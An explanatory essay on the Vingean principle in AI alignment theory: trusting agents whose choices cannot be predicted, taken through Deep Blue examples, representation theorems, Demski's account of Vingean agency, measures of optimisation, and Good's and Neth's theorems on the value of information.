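# The Vingean principle: theorems about agents whose choices their modellers cannot predict

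## What the Vingean principle says

The Vingean principle requires that a theory of when one agent (the modeller) should trust another (the modelled agent) allow for the modeller being unable to predict the modelled agent's particular choices. Trust then has to rest on general facts about how the modelled agent decides. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. It comes from research on machines that design or rewrite other machines, where the designer may be much less capable than the machine it designs.

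The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue will fail to predict all its moves, but can still be confident that it will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much of the early work on the subject, discusses its programmers in *Vingean uncertainty*, a page of Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment. They gave up the ability to foresee the program's moves by making it stronger than themselves, but they still knew how it chose them. It searched through possible continuations and picked moves that led towards positions it scored as winning. As such a program gets stronger, people can be more confident that it will win but less sure of its next move. Yudkowsky calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty.

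Yudkowsky uses an invented player, RandomBlue, to show that confidence in the result of a game is more than a summary of forecasts about individual moves. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a spectator assigns probabilities to the legal moves. Even a spectator who knows nothing can be well calibrated. If there are twenty legal moves and each is given 5 per cent, then moves rated at 5 per cent will turn up one time in twenty. RandomBlue picks its move by drawing from exactly those probabilities, so in any single position the spectator's forecasts for RandomBlue and Deep Blue are identical. Yet the spectator expects Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue, which spreads its moves over all the legal ones, to lose it.

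A surprising move also means something different from each player. If RandomBlue makes a move that the spectator rated as unlikely, the move probably deserved its low rating, and RandomBlue's opponent should win sooner than expected. If Deep Blue makes the same move, its opponent should worry. Deep Blue gives each legal move y a score, EU[y], which is its estimate of the chance of winning after y, and plays the move with the highest score. Suppose the spectator expected x and Deep Blue plays z. Then EU[z] > EU[x]. The most likely explanation is that z is stronger than the spectator could see, and not only that x was worse than it looked, because z also beat every other move, including several that the spectator thought better. The spectator therefore learns something about z, x and the other moves that Deep Blue passed over, but would learn nothing about them from RandomBlue's choice.

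This reasoning depends on Deep Blue being good at chess. A strange move from a beginner is usually a blunder, so the spectator needs some reason to think Deep Blue's strange moves are good, such as its record or an understanding of how it searches. An observer can have reason to think an agent is capable without knowing its goal. Yudkowsky imagines finding a huge, well-made alien machine with superconducting cables in it. One could infer that its builders were very capable and that the cables carry power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for.

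### From a rejected story to a condition on theorems

Vinge met the difficulty as a writer. The first story he sold in the United States, "Bookworm, Run!", was about intelligence amplification and appeared in *Analog* in 1966, as he told Strange Horizons in an interview. He never wrote the important sequel, which would have followed the first human with an amplified mind. He once tried something similar, but the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that every writer who tries to portray an intelligence greater than their own faces this problem. He also concluded that once such intelligences exist, the same problem will arise in history: extrapolation will break down and the world will pass beyond human understanding. He called that point a singularity, a word he first used in this sense, by his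 own account, on a conference panel in 1982.

Yudkowsky's *Vinge's Principle*, on Arbital, states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict exactly what more intelligent ones will do. (He calls the rule that no fictional character can be cleverer than its author Vinge's Law.) He rejects the further idea that people can know nothing about a mind greater than their own, and Deep Blue seems to support him. On this view, Campbell's verdict was too sweeping, because a novelist who cannot invent a superhuman character's moves can still describe its victory.

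The claim became a condition on theorems in 2013, when Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that replace themselves with new ones and act only on what they can prove. An agent's successor is any agent that it builds, or that it becomes by changing itself. The agent approves the successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, what internal state it will be in or what it will do. In a formal proof, the condition is almost a rule of grammar, requiring that the successor's actions appear only inside quantifiers, the logical terms "for every" and "there is". A proof may include the statement "for every action the successor takes, it has first proved that action safe", but not "the successor will take action 17".

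Vingean reflection is reasoning about an agent under this constraint, and the agent may be oneself. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* describes a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. A player able to examine its own workings would not take the minute if it believed it would use it to try to lose. But it cannot predict exactly what it will think, because if it could, it would not need the minute.

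Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares use the name "Vingean principle" in an abstract that appears in *New report* (2015), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the home of much of this work. They argue that theorists should study formal models that reflect the principle, and that the ordinary model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, does not. They instead study agents that reason about their successors by formal proof, though they grant that no real agent is likely to run on proofs alone.

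A decade later Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, restated the condition in terms of a trustor and a trustee. These may be two separate agents or one agent at two moments. The trustor trusts the trustee if, given the opportunity to modify it, the trustor does not prefer to. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them has no motive to change them in itself or its successors, so that they repeat over time as a tile repeats across a floor. On their reading of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, a theorem about tiling has to leave open that the trustor cannot foresee the trustee's actions, and has to derive trust from the trustee's more abstract properties. (Abram Demski has also built a definition of agency on the gap between predictable results and unpredictable moves.)

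This version applies more widely than Yudkowsky's because it does not require the trustee to be the more intelligent party. Demski and colleagues also justify it differently, arguing that no powerful agent could feasibly compute its response to every situation in advance, so it must do some new computation when a situation arises. An agent will therefore often be unable to predict its own later choices, even if it never becomes more intelligent.

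"Vinge's Principle" in Yudkowsky's sense is thus a claim about what people and machines can predict, while the Vingean principle is a requirement for theorems. The claim supports the requirement. If the claim is true, a theorem in which the trustor must know each of the trustee's choices may still be valid, but it covers only trustees that choose no better than the trustor does. This excludes the self-improving machines that prompted the research.

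### The imitation argument

Yudkowsky argues that a weaker player can't predict a stronger one's moves, because anyone who could predict them could also play them. Fallenstein and Soares compress this argument into a sentence. For a chess player named Anna, it runs as follows.

1. Suppose that in any position, before her clock runs out, Anna can work out the exact move that Deep Blue would make there.
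2. Then on each of her turns she can work out what Deep Blue would play in her seat, and play it.
3. Her moves now match Deep Blue's in every position, so against any opponent her games go just as Deep Blue's would.
4. She therefore plays at least as well as Deep Blue. (She may play better, since she is free to depart from its move if she ever sees an improvement.)
5. So a player who is worse than Deep Blue lacks the ability that step 1 supposes.

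The argument is valid, but Step 1 concerns only exact prediction in every position. A weaker player may lack that ability and still predict a great deal. Anna can foresee an obvious recapture, or a move that is the only legal one. Suppose that she correctly predicts Deep Blue's move nine times in ten and that her misses are independent. Her chance of predicting all forty moves in a game is then 0.9 to the fortieth power, or about 1.5 per cent, and a move she misses may well be the one that decides the game. The argument is also compatible with her assigning good probabilities to Deep Blue's next move.

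The argument's time limit matters just as much. A reader of the Arbital page objected that Deep Blue is only a program, so a person could carry out all its calculations by hand and arrive at its exact moves. Yudkowsky claims only that people can't predict the moves "without machine aid", and the reader conceded that the job would take an unfeasible amount of time. The objection is sound as far as it goes, and it is compatible with the argument, since with unlimited time and paper Anna could play as well as Deep Blue, as step 4 says. Unpredictability therefore depends on how much time and computation the predictor has. An agent with enough of both could predict its successor by running it through every situation in advance, but it would then have already done the thinking it wanted the successor to do.

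Noughts and crosses shows a different limit. The game is small enough to explore completely, and Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* points out that optimal play is not superhuman where people can already play optimally. The five steps remain valid, but step 5 does not apply because a careful adult plays as well as the best possible program. The adult may still be unsure which square a perfect program will take first, since every opening leads to a draw with best play, but this uncertainty does not put the adult at a disadvantage. How far the exception extends depends on what counts as part of the game. The same page notes that playing against a live human being, who might take a bribe or lose concentration, is a much richer problem than the grid alone. An advanced agent might also do no better than a person on problems so hard that extra computing power brings no improvement, such as searching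 for a single peak on a perfectly flat plain.

Step 2 also assumes that Anna can make any move she can name, which is easy to miss because it is true in chess. In tennis, she might know exactly where a better player is about to serve and still be unable to serve there herself. So the argument covers only superiority in choosing. An agent that is better because it is faster or stronger, and makes the choices anyone would make, can be entirely predictable.

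### What a theorem may assume

To test a theorem against the principle, we need to know what it assumes about the two agents, and a few standard definitions help. An agent is anything that receives observations and selects actions based on some preference about outcomes. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every observation the agent might make. Demski and colleagues write it as a function π from observations to actions, counting any memory as part of the observation. Even a small setting can allow a very large number of policies. On Black's first turn in chess, the board can be in any of twenty positions, one for each opening move by White, and Black has twenty legal replies in each. There are therefore 20²⁰ policies for that single turn, or about 10²⁶.

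Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each is. For an action a,

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome),

where P(outcome | a) is the probability of the outcome given that action, U is the value the agent puts on it, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. If a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, then a move that the agent expects to win 60 per cent of the time, draw 30 per cent and lose 10 per cent has an expected utility of 0.75. A maximiser of expected utility takes the action with the highest such figure. The mathematician's term for that action is the argmax, which names the option by description, as "whichever scores highest", without saying which option it is.

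With these terms in hand it is possible to separate three assumptions that proofs about trust tend to run together.

The Vingean principle rules out the assumption of **predictable choices**, which is that the modeller can work out each particular choice of the modelled agent. Under that assumption, the modeller knows the whole table of the policy, or at least every entry that matters. The principle permits much weaker knowledge, such as knowing only that Deep Blue plays the argmax of its scores. Anyone who has read a description of the program knows this, but most of them could not say whether the next move will be with a knight or a bishop.

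A **logically omniscient** reasoner instantly knows every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it knows. Few theorists would say this of any real person, but it comes with the standard mathematics of belief. As Briggs explains in *Distorted Reflection*, a coherent reasoner in the Bayesian model, which represents beliefs as probabilities, must give probability 1 to every necessary proposition. Truths of arithmetic are usually considered necessary, so even a person who has never worked out whether 2^67 − 1 is prime must be certain of the right answer.

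The traditional defence of such norms is the Dutch book, a set of bets that someone who breaks the laws of probability will accept and is sure to lose money on overall. Demski and colleagues observe that this defence implicitly assumes the bookmaker knows all the logical consequences of the bettor's beliefs. Losing money to a bookmaker who has only done more arithmetic is not a sign of irrationality. Ordinary reasoners are uncertain about facts that their information settles but that they have not yet worked out, which Demski and colleagues call computational uncertainty and others call logical uncertainty.

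**Perfect rationality.** The modelled agent always takes the action that is in fact best given its information and aims. Deep Blue does not meet this standard, because it plays the move with the highest estimated score, and an estimate can be wrong.

A logically omniscient modeller can predict an agent's choices if it knows the agent's program and inputs. Suppose the modeller knows that the agent runs program P on input s, and suppose that P always halts and involves no chance. Then there is exactly one action a for which "P, given s, returns a" is true, and this statement follows from the definition of P by calculation alone. It is therefore a logical truth, and a logically omniscient modeller gives it probability 1 without having to work through the calculation. Since the modeller is also certain that the agent is running P on s, it is certain that the agent will do a.

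A reasoner who is not logically omniscient can conclude much less from a program's complete text. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, considers two logically equivalent subroutines, which always return the same output when given the same input. Choosing the output of one therefore also settles the output of the other. But Dai adds that nobody can in general be certain of the consequences of a choice, because nobody is logically omniscient. The two texts determine that the subroutines are equivalent, but a reader may have both texts and fail to see it.

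RandomBlue can be used to check the derivation. If the spectator is logically omniscient and has Deep Blue's code, it assigns probability 1 to the move Deep Blue will make in each position. RandomBlue draws its moves from those probabilities, so it always plays the same move as Deep Blue and is equally strong. The two players differed only because the spectator had not done the calculation, and Arbital gives the same explanation.

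A modeller can be logically omniscient and still be unable to predict the agent's choices. If it knows the agent's program but not the input, it knows what the agent would choose for each possible input, which is the agent's entire policy, and is uncertain only about the world. (Random numbers that the program uses count as input here.) If it doesn't know the program, it may be unsure of the policy too. Either kind of uncertainty lets a theorem satisfy the Vingean principle as stated, but the agent can then be better than the modeller only by knowing facts the modeller doesn't, not by thinking harder about the facts they share.

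The weighted average above does not require a modeller to foresee anybody's choices. The problem that Fallenstein and Soares raise for expected utility arises if the probabilities have to belong to a logically omniscient reasoner who knows its successor's code. Demski and colleagues build their theorems on expected utility, but they allow for an agent that does not know the details of its own policy. In that agent's reasoning, a sentence such as "I do a" is neither contradictory nor certain. It is harder to say how far such an agent's probabilities can fall short of omniscience and still support a proof, and Demski and colleagues admit that their framework for this is unfinished.

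Perfect rationality is less closely connected with prediction. A modeller can know that an agent always makes the best move in chess without knowing what that move is. If the modeller is also logically omniscient and knows the agent's information and aims, they can work out the move without access to the agent's program, unless several moves tie for best. In noughts and crosses, an ordinary person can often do the same.

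A weaker assumption about the agent's quality fits the principle better. Arbital calls an agent efficient if it never makes a mistake that the modeller can predict. Such an agent may err often, as long as the modeller cannot tell beforehand where or in which direction. This assumption is enough to justify a chess player's worry when Deep Blue makes an odd move.

An assumption about the quality of a choice can also require too much knowledge, even if it doesn't mention any particular action. One theorem in *Understanding Trust* assumes that an agent's estimate of how well its own future choice will turn out is at least as high as the value it would compute by going through the options one by one. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the principle.

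## Theorems that read beliefs and goals off choices

Economists and philosophers often use a representation theorem to justify modelling an agent as a maximiser of expected utility. Such a theorem starts from the agent's preferences between every pair of options, including pairs the agent will never face. If those preferences satisfy a few axioms, there is a utility function, and in some theorems a probability function as well, such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. A modeller can therefore attribute goals and beliefs to an agent without looking inside it.

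Some economists take a preference to be just a disposition to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists take it to be a judgement that explains the choice. The difference hardly matters for the Vingean principle, because someone who knew all of a rational agent's judgements about which option is better would also know what it would choose.

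### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published their theorem in 1944. It concerns lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. A lottery may have other lotteries as prizes. If A ≾ B means that the agent likes B at least as much as A, the four axioms are:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≾ B or B ≾ A. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
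- Transitivity: if A ≾ B and B ≾ C, then A ≾ C.
- Continuity: if A ≾ B ≾ C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: if A ≾ B, then for any C and any p, the agent likes "B with probability p, otherwise C" at least as much as "A with probability p, otherwise C".

An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function u that gives each outcome a number. The preferences determine u except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

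Take Anna, the chess player from the imitation argument, and three outcomes: a win, a draw and a loss. A modeller offers her either a certain draw or a lottery in which she wins with some probability and otherwise loses. When the chance of winning is 0.5 she takes the draw. When it is 0.7 she takes the lottery, and at 0.6 she doesn't mind which she gets. If u(loss) = 0 and u(win) = 1, then

u(draw) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

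Anna therefore values a draw slightly more than the half point it earns in a tournament. If a loss were 1 and a win were 6, a draw would be 4, which is still six-tenths of the way from a loss to a win.

This number determines how Anna ranks every other lottery over the three outcomes. For example, a lottery that gives her a win with probability 0.5, a draw with probability 0.2 and a loss with probability 0.3 has an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.62, so she should prefer it to a certain draw. This follows from the axioms. By independence, the modeller can replace the draw inside the lottery with the 0.6 gamble that she likes equally well. She then has a 62 per cent chance of winning and otherwise loses, which is better than the 60 per cent chance that she likes as much as a draw.

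### What the modeller already has to know

The modeller obtained the figure of 0.6 by finding out what Anna would choose. The modeller can't then use this figure to explain or predict her indifference at 0.6, because it is that same indifference written as a utility.

The modeller could work out Anna's ranking of infinitely many other lotteries from one indifference because lotteries come with stated probabilities. Anna can't know anything about their prospects that the modeller doesn't, and skill wouldn't help her choose between them. A real chess move comes with no stated probabilities, so knowing that Anna values a draw at 0.6 doesn't reveal what she will play. To extend the theorem to her moves, the modeller would need to know the chances of winning, drawing and losing that she assigns to each move, or how she ranks the moves. Either would reveal her choice, which the Vingean principle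 says a modeller may be unable to predict.

In a weaker use of the theorem, a modeller who knows only that Anna's preferences satisfy the axioms can conclude that some utility function represents them, without knowing any of her choices. This complies with the principle but gives the modeller very little reason to trust her, since a player who always preferred to lose could also satisfy the axioms.

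In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage developed a theory that doesn't take probabilities as given. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. A stroll without an umbrella, for example, is miserable if it rains and very comfortable if it doesn't. An agent who would rather stake a prize on rain than on dry weather presumably thinks rain more likely. Savage used such comparisons to prove that preferences satisfying his axioms determine a single probability function as well as a utility function. But his agent has to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that produces a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody could perform this act even in principle. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided such acts by having the agent rank propositions, including propositions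 about what it will do, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding theorem. Preferences in this framework do not determine a single probability function (Steele and Stefánsson 2020, *Notes to Decision Theory*).

Savage's modeller therefore needs to see more choices than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Two states and three outcomes give 3² = 9 acts, and 36 pairs of acts to compare. Savage also assumes that states can be divided ever more finely, so his full list of acts is infinite.

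Savage's agent has to be logically omniscient. Savage treats two acts as the same act if they assign the same outcome to every state. A ticket that pays £100 if 2^67 − 1 is prime is therefore the same act as a worthless ticket, because that number is not prime, and the theory does not cover an agent who would pay a penny for it. Perfect rationality matters less, because the theorems require consistency but not skill. A modeller who applies them to a player who consistently makes bad moves may therefore attribute odd beliefs to that player.

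### Alice and Bob

In *Vingean Agency* (2022), Abram Demski argues that this way of modelling agents leaves out something important about them. Someone who proves a representation theorem starts from a position where they can predict all the agent's decisions, then attributes beliefs and desires to it. Demski describes an observer who cannot predict the agent's decisions.

Bob believes Alice knows everything he knows, and possibly more. He may not share her goals, but he expects her to achieve them at least as well as the best plan he can think of would. He can't predict what she will do, so he has to reason from what would be good or bad for her goals. Demski calls this Vingean agency. In one respect it seems to be the purest case of treating something as an agent, because Bob understands Alice entirely through her goals.

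It fits badly with the usual picture, in which an agent has beliefs as well as goals. Bob doesn't think that Alice is mistaken about anything, so his best guide to her beliefs is his own. Suppose that Alice wants some cheese, which is in either the left or the right passage of a maze, and that Bob thinks it is on the left with probability 0.7. He believes that Alice starts from the same information but also has a nose that picks the right passage nine times in ten. He then expects her to turn left with probability

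0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

If she turns left, his confidence that the cheese is there rises to 0.63/0.66, or about 95 per cent. If she turns right, it falls to 0.07/0.34, or about 21 per cent. In each case his new opinion is the same as hers. Before she moves, his estimate of what she believes is 0.66 × 0.95 + 0.34 × 0.21, or about 0.7, which is what he believes himself. Demski states generally that, in expectation, Bob's estimate of Alice's beliefs always matches his own, so he doesn't need to keep a separate record of her beliefs. When she turns left, he can conclude that the cheese is probably on the left.

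Bob has to know what Alice wants, and he has to be right that she knows at least as much as he does. He doesn't need to predict her turn or assume that she never errs, since her nose can be wrong in this example. A representation theorem doesn't help establish that she knows at least as much as Bob, because it derives an agent's beliefs from its choices without comparing them with anyone else's.

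Demski writes that Vingean agency "disappears when we look at it too closely". If Bob learns more than Alice, or gets better at working out the consequences of what he knows, he can eventually calculate her behaviour without considering what she wants. Demski imagines a spectrum from an Alice who knows everything Bob knows to an Alice so simple that Bob can predict her completely. In between, each knows some things that the other doesn't. For Demski, ants are close to the simple end, because he understands how they find the food in his house, but he usually finds it easier to think that they simply find it and ignore how.

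### Two definitions of optimisation

Demski suggests that two older definitions may belong at opposite ends of his spectrum. The first comes from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which treats optimisation as hitting a small target in a large space of possibilities. An observer needs a preference ordering over outcomes and a measure of how common each outcome would be without optimisation. The observer finds the share of possibilities that rank at least as high as the actual outcome, then takes the base-two logarithm of that share's reciprocal. If there are 2,048 equally likely outcomes and a process achieves the second best, then 2 out of 2,048, or 1/1,024, are at least as good. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, the process has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power. Each further bit halves the target, so a one-in-a-million outcome counts for about 20 bits.

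The observer can calculate this without knowing any of the steps that led to the outcome. Yudkowsky thinks that talk of optimisation is worthwhile only when the steps are hard to predict and the result is easy to predict. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing to that simpler description. He adds that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to treat humans as agents, since it could model their brains like the moving parts of a machine. This anticipates Demski's point about Alice by fourteen years.

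The measure depends heavily on what the observer thinks would have happened without the optimiser. Demski's *Meaning & Agency* (2023) illustrates the difficulty with Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving to the airport. The observer doesn't know which way the friend will turn at each junction, so the natural baseline is a driver who turns at random. But the observer expects the friend to reach the airport in good time whichever turns come up. To get the random driver, the observer has to remove the friend's competence from the model and leave everything else in place, which requires already knowing which part of the model is the agent.

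A reader objected that people do this routinely, as when they judge a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would have done. Demski agreed that it often works but doubted that anyone could turn it into satisfying mathematics without another way to detect agents. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) assumes a default distribution over outcomes, which may describe what happens if the agent does nothing. This makes the calculation well defined, but someone still has to specify what the agent is and what counts as its doing nothing.

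The number of bits is also weaker evidence of an optimiser than it seems, because the observer needs some idea of what an optimiser would have done as well as what would have happened by chance. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that if any optimiser in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there is no optimiser, however unlikely that outcome would be by chance.

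Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) uses neither the baseline nor the preference ordering. Flint considers a closed physical system that contains both whatever does the optimising and whatever it acts on. He counts it as an optimising system if it tends to move from anywhere in a broad set of configurations, its basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. His example is a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone takes down a wall during the night, the builders put it back up in the morning, and the chamber still ends up with a house in it. Billiard balls in motion have no such tendency, because moving one a few inches will probably change where they all come to rest.

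Under this definition, a system can optimise without containing an agent, as a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley and a growing tree both do. If a robot stands by to lift the ball over any barrier, the system withstands more kinds of disturbance, so Flint counts it as a stronger case of optimisation. Yudkowsky's measure depends on how improbable the result was, while Flint's depends on how much disturbance the system can withstand and still reach that result.

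Demski places Flint's definition at the predictable end of the spectrum, where the observer knows the whole system and can follow its path through time. This fits the mathematics, which describes where a system goes from each possible starting point, but it fits Flint's examples less well. Anyone can predict that the builders will finish the house without knowing who will lay which brick, just as a spectator can expect Deep Blue to win without knowing its moves. A definition can refer to a system's full behaviour even if nobody using it has calculated that behaviour.

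### Does it matter that agency disappears?

One reader of *Vingean Agency* did not see why the disappearance was a problem, since every abstraction becomes unnecessary once somebody can compute the level below it. For example, the densities of gases and Archimedes' principle explain why a helium balloon rises. Someone with enough computing power could make the same prediction by adding up the forces from all the individual molecules, but that doesn't make density a defective idea.

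Demski replied that his main concern was expected utility theory. It is in many ways the best-developed account of agency, but he thinks it makes no empirical predictions and has no clear link to other ideas of optimisation. He suspects this is partly because people try to describe agents without including the observer's uncertainty. He compared this to trying to understand entropy without uncertainty. Physicists who tried it might know about every atom in a balloon and notice that the balloon's size varies with temperature, but they would have no way to connect temperature with the atoms.

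Demski's remark about empirical predictions is a little too strong, because the axioms do constrain a pair of choices described by the economist Maurice Allais. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of $2,500. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first and the chance of $2,500 in the second. If u($0) = 0, the first choice implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both. A defender of the theory could reply that winning nothing is a different outcome for someone who gave up a sure $2,400, because it feels worse. But the more freely the modeller may redescribe outcomes after seeing the choices, the closer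 Demski's remark comes to being true.

A related objection is that many things besides agents have predictable results and unpredictable steps. In the discussion of *Meaning & Agency*, a reader observed that people who know very little about rocks or chemistry can still predict that mountains, which have no beliefs, will wear down. The objection seems correct, and it means that agency must involve more than an observer's ignorance of the steps. Bob also assumes that Alice's choices respond to what would serve her goals, which is why he can learn something about the cheese from her left turn.

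Another reader questioned whether Bob can use his own beliefs in place of Alice's. Suppose Bob is a mediocre physicist and Alice has just invented general relativity. He knows she believes time and space are relative, but doesn't understand what that means. When he predicts physical events, he should keep using Newton's physics, even where it contradicts what he knows she believes. The reader proposed that Bob keep a list of Alice's known beliefs to predict her in matters close to them, and use his own beliefs for everything else.

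Demski answered that Bob doesn't need two sets of beliefs. Because he trusts Alice, he also believes that time and space are relative, though he can't do anything with the belief. Similarly, most people watching a car mechanic share the mechanic's belief that wrenches are often useful in repairing a car, but the belief is too vague for them to work out which bolt to turn. Demski then found a harder case for his view. If Alice covers a whiteboard with mathematics that Bob can't even divide into equations, he may learn to expect certain symbols to appear. That expectation is about Alice's habits, and he could not have reached it by asking what he would do in her place. Demski was unsure what to make of this, but the case suggests that even an observer who trusts Alice completely may need some beliefs about her in particular.

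The most constructive suggestion in the discussion came from a reader who proposed defining agency relative to the observer's computing resources. The definition comes from algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly a program can describe something, and takes account of how much computation is required. The same system can then be an agent for an observer with little computing power and not for one with plenty, which builds Demski's spectrum into the definition. Unlike his Alice, an agent in this framework has a prior (a set of starting beliefs) as well as goals, so an observer can attribute beliefs to an agent that is too clever to predict. The reader included beliefs because Bob may have evidence that Alice lacks. If he moved the cheese while she was out of the room, he should expect her to look where it used to be, however intelligent she is. He shouldn't be certain, since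 she might infer what happened from a clue he missed. But even an arbitrarily intelligent machine would struggle to work out some facts about the world without any information from outside.

The later version in *Meaning & Agency* is also relative to an observer. Roughly, an observer sees something as an agent pursuing a goal if, after learning what it chose, the observer would make the same choice to further that goal. Children seem to be a counterexample. They are plainly agents, but an adult does most things better than a child and would often not copy the child's choices. Demski replied that children surprise him often enough in pursuit of their own goals to qualify. Where they don't, he would judge them from the standpoint of an observer with less time, memory or data. Another reader thought the available actions matter too. An adult picks things up more easily than a child, but would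 probably do worse than the child at choosing the force for each of the child's muscles.

Demski has not turned this definition into a theorem. He describes it as a sketch that could contribute to a new kind of representation theorem, in which the observer and the observed are agents of the same sort. For now, the definition takes the observer's beliefs as given.

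## Theorems about deferring to someone better informed

Bob could learn something about the cheese from Alice's turn in the maze because he assumed that she knew at least as much as he did. Philosophers and economists have proved several theorems about what follows from this kind of assumption. In the oldest and simplest case, the better-informed party is the same person a little later, after learning something. This literature deals with a situation similar to the Vingean one, in which someone has to decide whether to leave a choice to another party without knowing what that party will choose. It does not use the term "Vingean", and much of it is older than the research on self-modifying machines.

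### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility. Information is free if getting it changes only the agent's beliefs, not the options or the value of each outcome.

In the version that Neth (2023) gives in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, an agent with probabilities p has to pick one of a finite set of options. It can first learn which of several events is true. The events form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true. EU(f) is the expected utility of option f now, and EU(f | E) is its expected utility given event E. If the agent chooses now, it can expect max EU(f), the highest value that any option has. If it first learns that E is true, it updates by conditionalisation, so that its new probability for any proposition is its old probability for that proposition given E. It then takes the best option by its new probabilities.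 Before it knows which event it will learn, the value of waiting is

Σ p(E) × max EU(f | E),

where the sum runs over all the events. Good's theorem states that this is at least as high as max EU(f). The proof is short.

1. Let g be an option that is best now, so that EU(g) = max EU(f).
2. The expected utility of g now is the average of its expected utilities given each event the agent might learn: EU(g) = Σ p(E) × EU(g | E).
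3. Whatever the agent learns, g is still available, so the best option at that point is at least as good as g: max EU(f | E) ≥ EU(g | E).
4. Multiplying both sides by p(E) and adding up over the events gives Σ p(E) × max EU(f | E) ≥ EU(g) = max EU(f).

The two sides are equal only if g is still a best option whatever the agent learns. Otherwise the information has some positive value.

For example, suppose option one pays 10 or 4 with equal chance and option two always pays 5. An agent who acts now takes option one and can expect ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7. If a free and perfectly reliable signal first reveals what option one will pay, the agent takes option one when it pays 10 and option two otherwise. It can then expect ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5, so the signal is worth 0.5.

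This proof does not require the agent to predict its later choice, so the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle in this respect. The choice appears only as a maximum, and the agent does not yet know which E it will learn.

Good's theorem is less helpful about thinking than about gathering evidence. It assumes an agent with coherent probabilities, and the information has to settle something those probabilities leave open. A chess player who wonders whether to think for another minute would learn only things that follow from the position and the rules, which she already knows. If she were logically omniscient, she would already be certain of them, and the extra minute would be worth nothing by Good's formula. The theorem therefore supports trust in a later self that has seen more, but not in one that has only thought for longer.

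### When the learner may react badly

Good also assumes that the agent is certain it will conditionalise. Neth emphasises that this is different from assuming that it will conditionalise. An agent might update perfectly all its life and still think there is some chance that it will fail to do so next time, in which case Good's proof does not apply to it.

In the illustration, someone who always reacts wrongly to the signal takes option two after good news and option one after bad news. They get ½ × 5 + ½ × 4 = 4.5. Suppose the agent thinks it will react wrongly with probability q, whichever signal it sees. It can then expect

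7.5 × (1 − q) + 4.5 × q = 7.5 − 3q

from looking at the signal. This is less than 7 once q is greater than 1/6. Beyond that point the agent should refuse to look, even though the signal is free and always accurate.

A wrong reaction to good news lowers the agent's payoff by 5, while a wrong reaction to bad news lowers it by only 1. An agent that ignores bad news always takes option one and gets 7, as if it had never seen the signal. Good's proof therefore doesn't require perfect rationality. Step 3 still holds if the later choice is at least as good as g given each event, and the theorem still holds if this is true on average. An agent can safely look at the signal if it trusts itself to do no worse than it would have done uninformed.

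Neth calls agents modest if they are not certain that they will conditionalise, and argues that reasonable people are modest. Whether someone will conditionalise tomorrow is an empirical question, since a stroke tonight could prevent it. Psychologists have found that people often neglect how common something was to begin with, or expect tails after a run of heads from a fair coin. Someone who starts out certain that they will conditionalise, and does so, can never come to doubt it. They would remain certain even after learning that they had just taken a drug that makes people fail to conditionalise.

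In one of Neth's examples, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin whose bias she doesn't know. She may first watch the first toss. If it lands heads, she should give a second head a probability of 2/3. A small bet that wins or loses $1 then has an expected gain of 1/3 of a dollar, while a large bet that wins $2 or loses $10 has an expected loss of $2. But Ann suspects she might read too much into one toss and make the large bet. If she gives this a probability of ε, watching is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative when ε is greater than 1/7. (Neth has the overconfident Ann put the chance of a second head at 0.9. At that figure the two bets look equally good, so she would have to be slightly more confident to prefer the large one.) Neth thinks similar worries explain some sensible habits, such as marking essays without looking at the students' names.

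Neth also proves the general result that every modest agent faces some possible decision in which it should turn down free information. The proof assumes that the range of possible utilities is wide enough and that the agent's departures from conditionalisation are unrelated to which option is actually best. The second assumption excludes clairvoyants, for instance. Someone who sees a coin land heads and can somehow foresee that the next toss will be tails does not conditionalise on what they saw, but chooses better as a result.

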